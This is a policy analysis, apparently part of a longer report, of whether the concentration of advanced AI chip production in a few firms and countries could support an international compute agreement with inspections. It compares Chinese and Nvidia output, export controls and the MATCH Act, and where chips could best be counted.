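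One reply is that better algorithms also help developers who have many chips. Patel argues that more computing power always helps a developer train a better model, and he points out that founders of Chinese AI companies describe computing power as their main constraint. This reply is strong if the worry is about who leads, but much weaker if the worry is that models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, because developers who are behind would eventually reach that level. Patel better addresses this second worry by pointing out that running a model also takes chips. A million copies of a skilled AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand, and a group that trained such a model on ten chips couldn't run anywhere near a million copies.

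Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss. They still expect that, after about five years of serious work, inspectors could verify rules on what data centres compute. But on these assumptions, the rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so inspectors would need access to more places, which makes the consent of governments matter more.

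### Chokepoints as a temporary aid

A middle position is that chokepoints are real but temporary, so governments should use them to reach an agreement while they last. Patel comes close to this in his interview with Huang. He accepts that China will probably make enough chips eventually, but he thinks the next few years are critical. He wants to spend them preparing defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the same reasoning could apply to negotiating a treaty.

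On this view, a chokepoint has to last only until an agreement is in force and inspectors can check compliance without relying on the chokepoint. Nuclear history suggests that reaching an agreement could take eleven years, or until 2037 for an effort that began in 2026. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Governments then took three years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. Most of the delay came before serious talks began, so governments that started promptly might need only four years. If they built the inspection system at the same time, that would be the longer task, at the five years Harack and colleagues allow for it.

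A chokepoint may not last as long if supplier states use it. If they threaten to withhold chips to speed up negotiations, buyers have more reason to develop substitutes. A country that expects to make its own chips in five years may also drag out the negotiations. Scher and colleagues would try to preserve the chokepoint by restricting chipmaking equipment and research, but those restrictions need an agreement first. But supplier states that know their advantage is shrinking have a reason to settle early and to accept limits on themselves that they would otherwise refuse.

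Governments would also need something to replace the chokepoint. Chatham House still regards export controls as a key tool but proposes adding other layers. Governments could set thresholds for training compute, control who may use a model and on what scale, and verify customers who access frontier systems through the cloud. Chatham House thinks a rival would find it much harder to evade all of these than one or two. But the layers work only if countries coordinate them, because developers can exploit any gap between national rules. The temporary view therefore requires broad agreement, and relies less on chips and more on diplomacy.

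### The disputed facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact:

- How few firms and countries can make advanced AI chips, and how quickly could others join them?
- How soon could China, or any other country that is cut off, make enough good chips for a frontier program?
- How many chips can smugglers move unnoticed, and how much computing can a developer rent abroad?
- Can inspectors tell what a data centre is computing without learning its owner's secrets?
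- How much can developers do with the chips they already have, and how fast are their computing needs falling?
- Which governments would have to consent, and would they?
- When earlier agreements relied on a few suppliers, did they hold, and for how long?

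## How few firms and countries make AI chips

Outside China, the main steps in making an AI chip depend on firms in just four places: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. At three of the five steps below, a single company has nearly the whole market.

| Step | Firms | Share | State with authority | Time a newcomer would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and others | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing power in use in late 2025 | United States | A year or more per chip, for an experienced firm |
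| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All | Netherlands | Decades, going by ASML's own history |
| Logic fabrication (5 nm and finer) | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | TSMC: about 90% | Taiwan | Years to build a plant, longer to match TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Virtually all high-end AI chips | Taiwan | Probably a few years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them | South Korea, United States | Years |

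Nvidia's share comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the TSMC figures come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data. The split among the memory makers is less clear. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world market was then $8 billion to $9.5 billion a quarter, which would give Micron between a fifth and a quarter of it and the two Korean firms most of the rest.

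The entry times are much rougher than the shares. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, but that estimate is for companies like Nvidia and AMD, with tens of thousands of employees. A second developer of EUV machines might need less time than ASML did, since it would know that the method works. The CNAS finding that new fabrication and memory capacity takes years applies to firms that already have the skills. Packaging is probably the easiest manufacturing step to expand. TSMC went from roughly 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to roughly 70,000 two years later, though a newcomer would have to learn the process first.

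Authority over these firms is also less clearly divided than the table suggests. When the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, the rule also applied to Samsung, a Korean company, and Epoch AI finds that it effectively closed the Chinese market. The United States can therefore stop some sales by firms in other supplier countries. But it needs the local government's permission to inspect a Korean or Taiwanese factory, so cutting off a buyer may require fewer governments to cooperate than checking production does.

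### How much of each step goes into AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output. A fuller version of the model gives about 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for logic. In both versions, each share is a simple ratio:

share of a step = components used in a designer's chips ÷ world supply of that component

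To calculate the numerator, Epoch AI divides each designer's revenue by estimated chip prices to find how many chips it sold. It adds chips that the designers had made but not sold, including Nvidia chips blocked by American export rules. It then shifts the figures eight to ten weeks earlier, because making a chip uses memory and packaging capacity well before the chip is sold. Finally, it works out how much silicon, packaging and memory each type of chip needs, allowing for parts that fail.

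World supply also has to be estimated, because TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process but not the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90% of the market, the world made about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI relies on industry analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity. It measures memory supply in dollars, using Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025.

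Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values. It also compared its results with other analysts' estimates. JP Morgan, for instance, estimated Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The agreement is slightly less reassuring because some of the analysts used for comparison, such as TrendForce and SemiWiki, also supplied inputs to the model. But errors of this kind are far too small to explain the gap between about 90% and about 12%.

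### Where to monitor

AI chips are easiest for inspectors to count at CoWoS packaging plants, where nearly everything on the line is an AI chip. At a leading-edge logic factory, about nine wafers in ten become something else, such as processors for phones and PCs. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. Inspectors would also have fewer wafers to track at packaging plants. Epoch AI's original estimate for 2025 was about 600,000 packaging wafers, compared with more than 3 million advanced logic wafers.

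Failed parts are another reason to count chips at packaging. Between 15% and 50% of advanced logic dies typically fail testing, and a dishonest manufacturer could hide many working dies among them. In the more mature forms of CoWoS, only 1% to 5% of packages fail. But 1% of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's 2026 shipments is still 230,000 H100e, enough to matter for a treaty, so inspectors would need to see the failed packages destroyed.

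Memory shipments provide a second count to check against the first. An accelerator needs its HBM at the packaging stage, so if memory makers ship more than the known packaging plants use, someone may be building accelerators elsewhere. As a crude example, about 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four American designers in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling before the American controls took effect, which explains much of it, and the unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

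So outsiders working from public data can notice a diversion worth billions of dollars, but they would miss a smaller one that still breaks a treaty. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need a count accurate to well under 0.1%. Only the manufacturers' own records, checked on site, could come close to that accuracy. Governments already have some use for this sort of accounting. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that American licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China require evidence that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

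Inspectors who watch packaging plants would also need a record of every AI die that leaves a logic factory, because a manufacturer could send dies to a packaging plant that nobody had declared. But they could do their closest counting at the packaging plants, where the fewest other products could be mistaken for AI chips.

This advice may become outdated. The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% at the start of 2025 to about 84% by the end of the year, as TSMC expanded. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process, so AI will take a larger share of the most advanced logic production. Packaging plants will probably remain the best place to count chips, but logic factories should become easier to monitor than they were in 2025.

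### Fabrication is becoming more concentrated

TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The share has since reached a new high, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover both old and new kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's lead in the processes used to make AI chips.

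Samsung comes closest to being a complete second source. It makes HBM and leading-edge logic chips and offers advanced packaging, so in principle it could build an entire accelerator, though it would still need ASML's machines. But The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung's share of contract chipmaking fell from 9.4% in 2024 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of Samsung's new advanced work is on base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, and much of that memory goes into chips that TSMC makes and packages.

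Catching up with TSMC is very expensive. UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) cites semiconductor commentator Lu Hsing-chih, who expects TSMC's capital spending to be $62 billion in 2026 and around $93 billion in 2027. Samsung's contract chipmaking business brought in $12.6 billion in all of 2025. The same article says Samsung is still trying to raise the yield of its 2 nm process, the proportion of chips that work.

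Intel also has EUV machines and its own packaging methods. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of advanced logic capacity, which leaves at most 15% for Intel, Samsung and everyone else. A big order from an AI chip designer could raise their share, especially while TSMC's advanced lines are full. Inspectors would then have a few more factories to watch, but these would belong to companies in the United States and South Korea, which are already supplier states.

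TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, although most of its production remains in Taiwan. In late 2025 it was making dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona but sending them to Taiwan for packaging. Plants abroad give more governments influence over the supply of chips, but that supply still depends on one company. It will still depend on Taiwan, too, unless packaging also moves abroad.

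There is little sign of new firms entering the HBM market. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A shortage this long would normally attract new firms, but large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines, which would add capacity at a firm that inspectors would be watching anyway.

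### More designers still share one foundry

Design is the step that is clearly spreading to more firms. Google develops its TPUs with the American chip company Broadcom, and they are now the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026), Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, around a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in an average quarter of 2026.

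AI developers are also ordering chips of their own. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026) reports that Broadcom has six customers for its custom accelerators and that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has begun shipping. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026) reports that Broadcom told investors it expects its AI chip revenue to double in each of the next two years, to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, though this company forecast may prove too hopeful. Meta and Microsoft also have their own designs but make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

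Custom AI chips give customers real competition to Nvidia, but they do much less for a country that wants chips free of outside control, because the same factories make them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Broadcom's most advanced platform stacks dies with a TSMC process, joins them with CoWoS and has room for up to 12 stacks of HBM. A government that had its own chip designed this way would escape Nvidia's prices and perhaps its software. It would still need TSMC and one of the three memory makers to fill the order, and each could refuse.

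A designer can't easily switch manufacturers either, because the finished design describes the chip's physical layout in detail for a particular manufacturer's process. Moving to Samsung or Intel would mean redoing much of that work, which might take a year or more, judging by IAPS's estimate for a new chip.

Newcomers also depend on a few companies for help with design. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) projects that Broadcom will have 60% of the design-partner market for custom server chips in 2027. It also projects more competition from an alliance between Google and the Taiwanese company MediaTek.

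Controls that depend on chip design become weaker as more firms design AI chips. If an agreement required chips to report their location, for example, every designer, not just Nvidia, would have to build in the feature. Counting chips at the factory avoids this problem because TSMC would record a new designer's chips in the same way as Nvidia's.

### The number of chips to follow

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

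The number of physical chips this adds is less certain. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report that the world has about 20 million AI chips and is on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. Their projection assumes that the number of chips doubles every nine months. But Epoch AI's nine-month figure is for computing power, and each generation of chip is more powerful than the last, so 200 million is probably too high. TSMC's packaging capacity also suggests that the number of chips is growing more slowly than the projection assumes. Industry estimates put that capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and about 100,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of roughly two-fifths.

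The number of devices inspectors had to track would therefore grow more slowly than total computing power, but each device they lost would matter more. Four average Nvidia accelerators from 2026 already come close to the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e for an unmonitored site. If Nvidia's shipments grew 2.5-fold in 2027, a 0.1% counting error would rise from 23,000 H100e to nearly 58,000.

Most of this growth has so far gone to the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, the United States has received 72% of AI computing power, China about 10% (including the chips it makes itself), and all other countries combined about 18%. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about dozens of national programs at the frontier, but total supply is growing so fast that a small share could soon be enough for a frontier program.

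### The danger in relying on Taiwan

Because few firms and countries make AI chips, the chips are easier to count, but their supply is also easier to disrupt. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the world's new AI chips and end inspections there, because inspectors couldn't work in a war zone or get past a blockade.

They would also lose track of chips part-way through production. A logic die is typically finished about ten weeks before the accelerator it goes into is sold. At the rate Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, ten weeks of production is more than 4 million H100e, much of it in Taiwan as loose dies and half-finished packages. The dies would be of little use without memory and packaging, but whoever held the island might also hold packaging plants. Data centres elsewhere would keep running on the chips they already had.

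A conflict would also do political damage. The United States and China, the intended leaders of the draft treaty, could end up on opposite sides. Governments that had accepted the arrangement in return for a steady supply of chips would lose that supply and have a strong reason to build their own factories.

Spreading production among a few supplier states would reduce this risk and require modestly more inspections. The supplier argument would still hold, because it depends on there being few producers, even if they aren't all in Taiwan. TSMC plants in Arizona with their own packaging, or a stronger Samsung, would make an agreement sturdier even though supply would be less concentrated.

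### What would defeat the premise

TSMC's market share is a poor measure of whether the premise holds. If its share of advanced logic fell from 90% to 50% because Samsung and Intel had taken the rest, inspectors would have two more companies to deal with, both in supplier states, but their work would otherwise change little. If TSMC kept 95% but a country outside the agreement made the other 5% from start to finish, the agreement could fail, because that country could supply its own frontier program, or someone else's, with chips no inspector had seen.

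The stricter an agreement is, the less uninspected chip production it can withstand. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even one uninspected factory making 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would be far too much. An agreement meant only to keep outsiders well behind the leaders could still work with more.

But the outsider would need to be able to do every step of production. A country that could print advanced dies but had to import its HBM would still depend on the three companies that make it, and a country that could make both would still need advanced packaging. The premise fails when one country, or a group of countries outside the agreement, can do every step at a useful scale. Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, already accounted for roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025.

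## China's own chips and other national chip efforts

China is the only country outside the present group of supplier states that makes AI chips in large numbers. Huawei designs most of them, and it increasingly relies on SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, for the logic dies. But Chinese-branded chips may contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought the dies through another Chinese company, in breach of American export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. The supplier argument depends on how many chips China could make without foreign supplies.

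### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, under 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. At the edge of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has roughly seven times the computing power.

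Memory is Huawei's scarcest input, so Epoch AI estimated how much it could get from each source and which chips could use it. The largest foreign source is a stockpile of about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms accumulated before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got four-fifths of this stockpile and, after subtracting what Huawei has used since, estimates that enough remains for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 would raise the total to 430,000, though Epoch AI calls the smuggled amount highly speculative.

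| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column is based on the chips' peak speeds and adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total because of rounding. Chips with foreign memory supply over two-fifths of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Chips with Chinese HBM supply only 120,000 H100e, about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

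Even that may be too high. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned only limited production of its newest HBM by the end of the year. Nobody has confirmed any output from XMC, the second Chinese source of HBM in Epoch AI's model.

The 950PR is the hardest of these chips for inspectors to count. Huawei built it to process prompts, which takes less memory bandwidth than generating answers. Epoch AI infers from a photograph that its memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. But Huawei markets a card based on the same chip as having HBM of Huawei's own design, without naming the manufacturer. If Epoch AI is right, any count based on HBM shipments would miss half of Huawei's chips, and inspectors would have to rely on records from logic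 factories and packaging plants.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have sold chips totaling about 904,000 H100e to date, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Nine designers other than Huawei, led by Alibaba's T-Head, account for a little over a fifth of that total. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for 2026 leaves them out, so it understates what China as a whole will add this year.

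### What 880,000 H100e could train

In a race for the best model, 4% of Nvidia's output is a severe handicap. A compute cap, however, is a fixed number, and a country can exceed it without coming anywhere near Nvidia. Suppose China pooled a year of Huawei's production for a single training run of 100 days, and each H100e achieved a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, as in the earlier examples:

880,000 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.2 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

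This much compute is thirty times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order and three thousand times the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed. The pooled chips would pass that cap in under 50 minutes.

China is unlikely to pool its chips this way. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply, that much of it goes to running models, and that large clusters of Huawei chips have had poor utilization. The training runs Huawei has disclosed used only several thousand chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

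These problems matter very little under a strict cap, though they matter a great deal at the frontier. Huawei planned to start shipping a system of 8,192 linked Ascend 950s in late 2026. At the rate assumed above, one such system would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, or in two weeks at half that rate. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would be enough for 39 such systems.

Under the draft treaty, China would be a founding member and inspectors would count these chips like any others. The count would have to be as strict as the one for Nvidia, even though Huawei's output is much smaller. An error of 0.1% would be 880 H100e, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Counting would also be harder in China because manufacturers there have more rejects, and working dies could be hidden among them. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites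 industry estimates that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work when Chinese manufacturers use older machines for advanced processes, compared with the usual 80%. Huawei is also building its own factories through a network of related companies, so inspectors couldn't assume that SMIC's records cover everything.

A looser agreement could tolerate Huawei's present output for some years. But the 4% figure compares Huawei alone with everything Nvidia sells, and Nvidia's chips are spread across many developers. If China pooled its chips in a single project, that project would be closer to the largest American developers than the figure suggests.

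### Memory first, then transistor density

Two shortages hold Huawei back. It can't get enough HBM, and SMIC can't fit as many transistors on a die as TSMC can. Epoch AI separates their effects by considering only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would make Nvidia's output about 100 times as large. It describes this as the constraint starting to shift from memory to chip performance. By its figures, the two gaps would be about equal in 2028, and chip performance would become the larger problem only after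 that.

The memory forecast starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of this HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

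The percentage does not show how fast Chinese supply would grow. Chip output based on Chinese HBM would rise about eightfold in two years, while Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but inspectors would have to account for many more chips in China.

Transistor density is harder to fix. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints its finest features with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, exposing the same layer several times. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should add around 20%. Huawei still plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028, so it will have to use bigger dies or put more of them in each package. Yet it made the Ascend 950's dies smaller, about 400 square millimetres instead of 665, probably because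 too many large dies from SMIC would have been defective.

Nvidia is meanwhile moving to both denser processes and larger packages. It also reportedly plans to stack two layers of logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, which would give them nearly four times the density of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

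### The most optimistic forecasts

**SMIC.** Patel and colleagues made the boldest forecast for logic. In September 2025 they estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called conservative. They calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, a sixth of Nvidia's output, so a breakthrough in memory could quickly raise Huawei's output.

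The same analysts' forecast also shows how easily predictions about China can miss a workaround. They wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's estimate is 50% higher than that figure, largely because Huawei put slower memory into 750,000 chips intended for a narrower use.

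SMIC looks more likely to increase its output than to make finer chips. Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. But David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink chip features any further with the tools they have.

**CXMT** runs three factories, each processing about 100,000 wafers a month, and is building or negotiating others that could take the total past 600,000. It can afford to expand because a worldwide memory shortage helped it earn a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But it is struggling to make HBM. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that only 20% to 30% of its newest HBM chips work, against around 70% at SK Hynix, and that in tests the chips performed more like the previous generation. Matching SK Hynix's yield would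 more than double CXMT's HBM output without more wafers.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China processed 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. This is a very favourable case, and some outside forecasts reach only 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI stresses that this output would still be less than a fifth of its estimate for Nvidia in 2028, and that the calculation is much rougher than its others because the Huawei chip involved has no published specifications. Still, it would be more than half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026. If reaching an agreement and building its inspection system took four or five years, China might have a supply on this scale by then.

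**Chinese EUV** is further away. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

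The technical details support the doubters. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts and exhibited the device switched off. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that early machines in ASML's NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for volume production. Langdao Silex also seems to measure power where the light is created, while ASML's figures are measured after some of that light is lost. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019. A Chinese developer might not take as long, but besides the light source it would need mirrors, wafer stages and the machine's other parts. A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China is developing EUV equipment, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), but gave no date.

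China is closer to replacing the older machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, and is moving towards limited commercial use. These machines could let SMIC keep expanding production on its current processes without ASML. They wouldn't let SMIC catch up with TSMC, but its current processes are good enough to break a cap.

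Huawei also plans to increase transistor density without EUV by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process this way by 2031. The first phone chip to use LogicFolding went on sale in October 2026, but Huawei doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI shows that stacking is harder for large AI chips because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. Pairing untested dies would then produce a working stack about half the time for phones and 1–2% of the time for large AI chips.

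### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further restrictions would make China develop rival technology faster. He has an interest in selling more machines, as Nvidia's Huang does in selling more chips, but some evidence supports him. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending $7.3 billion that year. It has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

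CXMT's HBM is perhaps the clearest example. CXMT throws away three-quarters of what it makes, so it couldn't normally compete with SK Hynix. But American rules keep SK Hynix out of China, which gives CXMT customers and the practice it needs to improve. Huawei's software could benefit in the same way as controls push more of Chinese developers' work onto its Ascend chips. Few of these developers had helped Huawei find and fix the software's faults, because they used Nvidia hardware while they could get it. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips.

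The main evidence on the other side is how few chips Huawei makes. Patel and colleagues argue that controls on high-bandwidth memory are the reason it couldn't produce 5 million 910Cs in 2026. China's negotiators asked Washington to relax those controls during trade talks, which suggests that Beijing also thinks they hurt more than they help. The controls did not create China's wish for independence either. The Chinese government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, the year before the United States barred ZTE from its American suppliers, and Patel and colleagues think it would have sought control of its own chips even without the controls.

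Both sides may be right, because controls can increase the effort China puts into making chips while reducing how many it can make. The effect depends on what a supplier state withholds. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while a ban on memory and manufacturing equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The evidence so far suggests that the limits on production outweigh the added effort for now, but that the added effort will matter more as Chinese factories improve. Controls have probably delayed China's progress by several years, but they will probably also leave its chip industry harder to influence.

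Supplier countries have also wasted some of this time by announcing restrictions before enforcing them. The United States published its HBM rules on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between, more than half of the eventual stockpile. Chinese firms have also stocked up on equipment, because Dutch and Japanese rules often follow American ones six months later or not at all.

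### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act, which American senators introduced in April 2026, is meant to close the gap between American export rules and those of US allies. China can't buy EUV machines, and the Netherlands already requires licences for some immersion DUV models. The bill would restrict most of the rest. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version gives diplomats 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allied governments to adopt similar controls. If they fail and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign companies' equipment. By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

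ASML has the most to lose among foreign toolmakers. It expects China to supply about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29% in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Sales to China also help fund the research that keeps ASML ahead of future Chinese rivals. The damage would extend beyond AI to cars and household electronics, which use 28 nm chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and would need new DUV machines to make more.

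A sales ban would slow SMIC's expansion but leave it the lithography machines it already has. Servicing rules would affect those machines, which need regular maintenance and software updates. The Senate version of the bill would have required licences for servicing at designated Chinese plants, with a policy of refusing them. Eastland reports in Business Standard that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so toolmakers would need American permission but would not face an outright ban. This makes the bill less of a threat to SMIC's current production. It may also avoid helping ASML's Chinese rivals. A lithography veteran quoted under a pseudonym by Hindustan Times predicts that if ASML had to abandon its machines in China, a Chinese competitor would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

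The bill's timetable could encourage stockpiling. Allies would have eight months to comply, including the extension, and Chinese factories could use that time to buy whatever remained legal. If the Dutch and Japanese governments limited sales during the talks, the bill would probably delay Chinese expansion by a few years. If they didn't, the bill could first lead to another stockpile like the one Huawei has been using up since 2024.

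### Chip design and chip factories in other countries

Few other countries are trying to make advanced AI chips themselves. Several have companies that design them, which is far cheaper, but these companies rely on existing manufacturers, as Google and OpenAI do for their custom chips. Samsung makes the AI chips of the South Korean start-up Rebellions, and TSMC makes those of its rival FuriosaAI. SiPearl, a French company that designs processors for European supercomputers, also uses TSMC.

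Japan is the main exception. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, has built a plant in Hokkaido for a 2 nm process based on IBM technology. It announced its first working test transistors in July 2025 and aimed to begin volume production in 2027. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan would have authority over a logic factory as well as over toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron. Rapidus would still depend on ASML for EUV machines, and anyone using its dies in a large AI accelerator would probably have to buy HBM from one of the three established makers. If an agreement included Japan, inspectors would have one more factory to cover.

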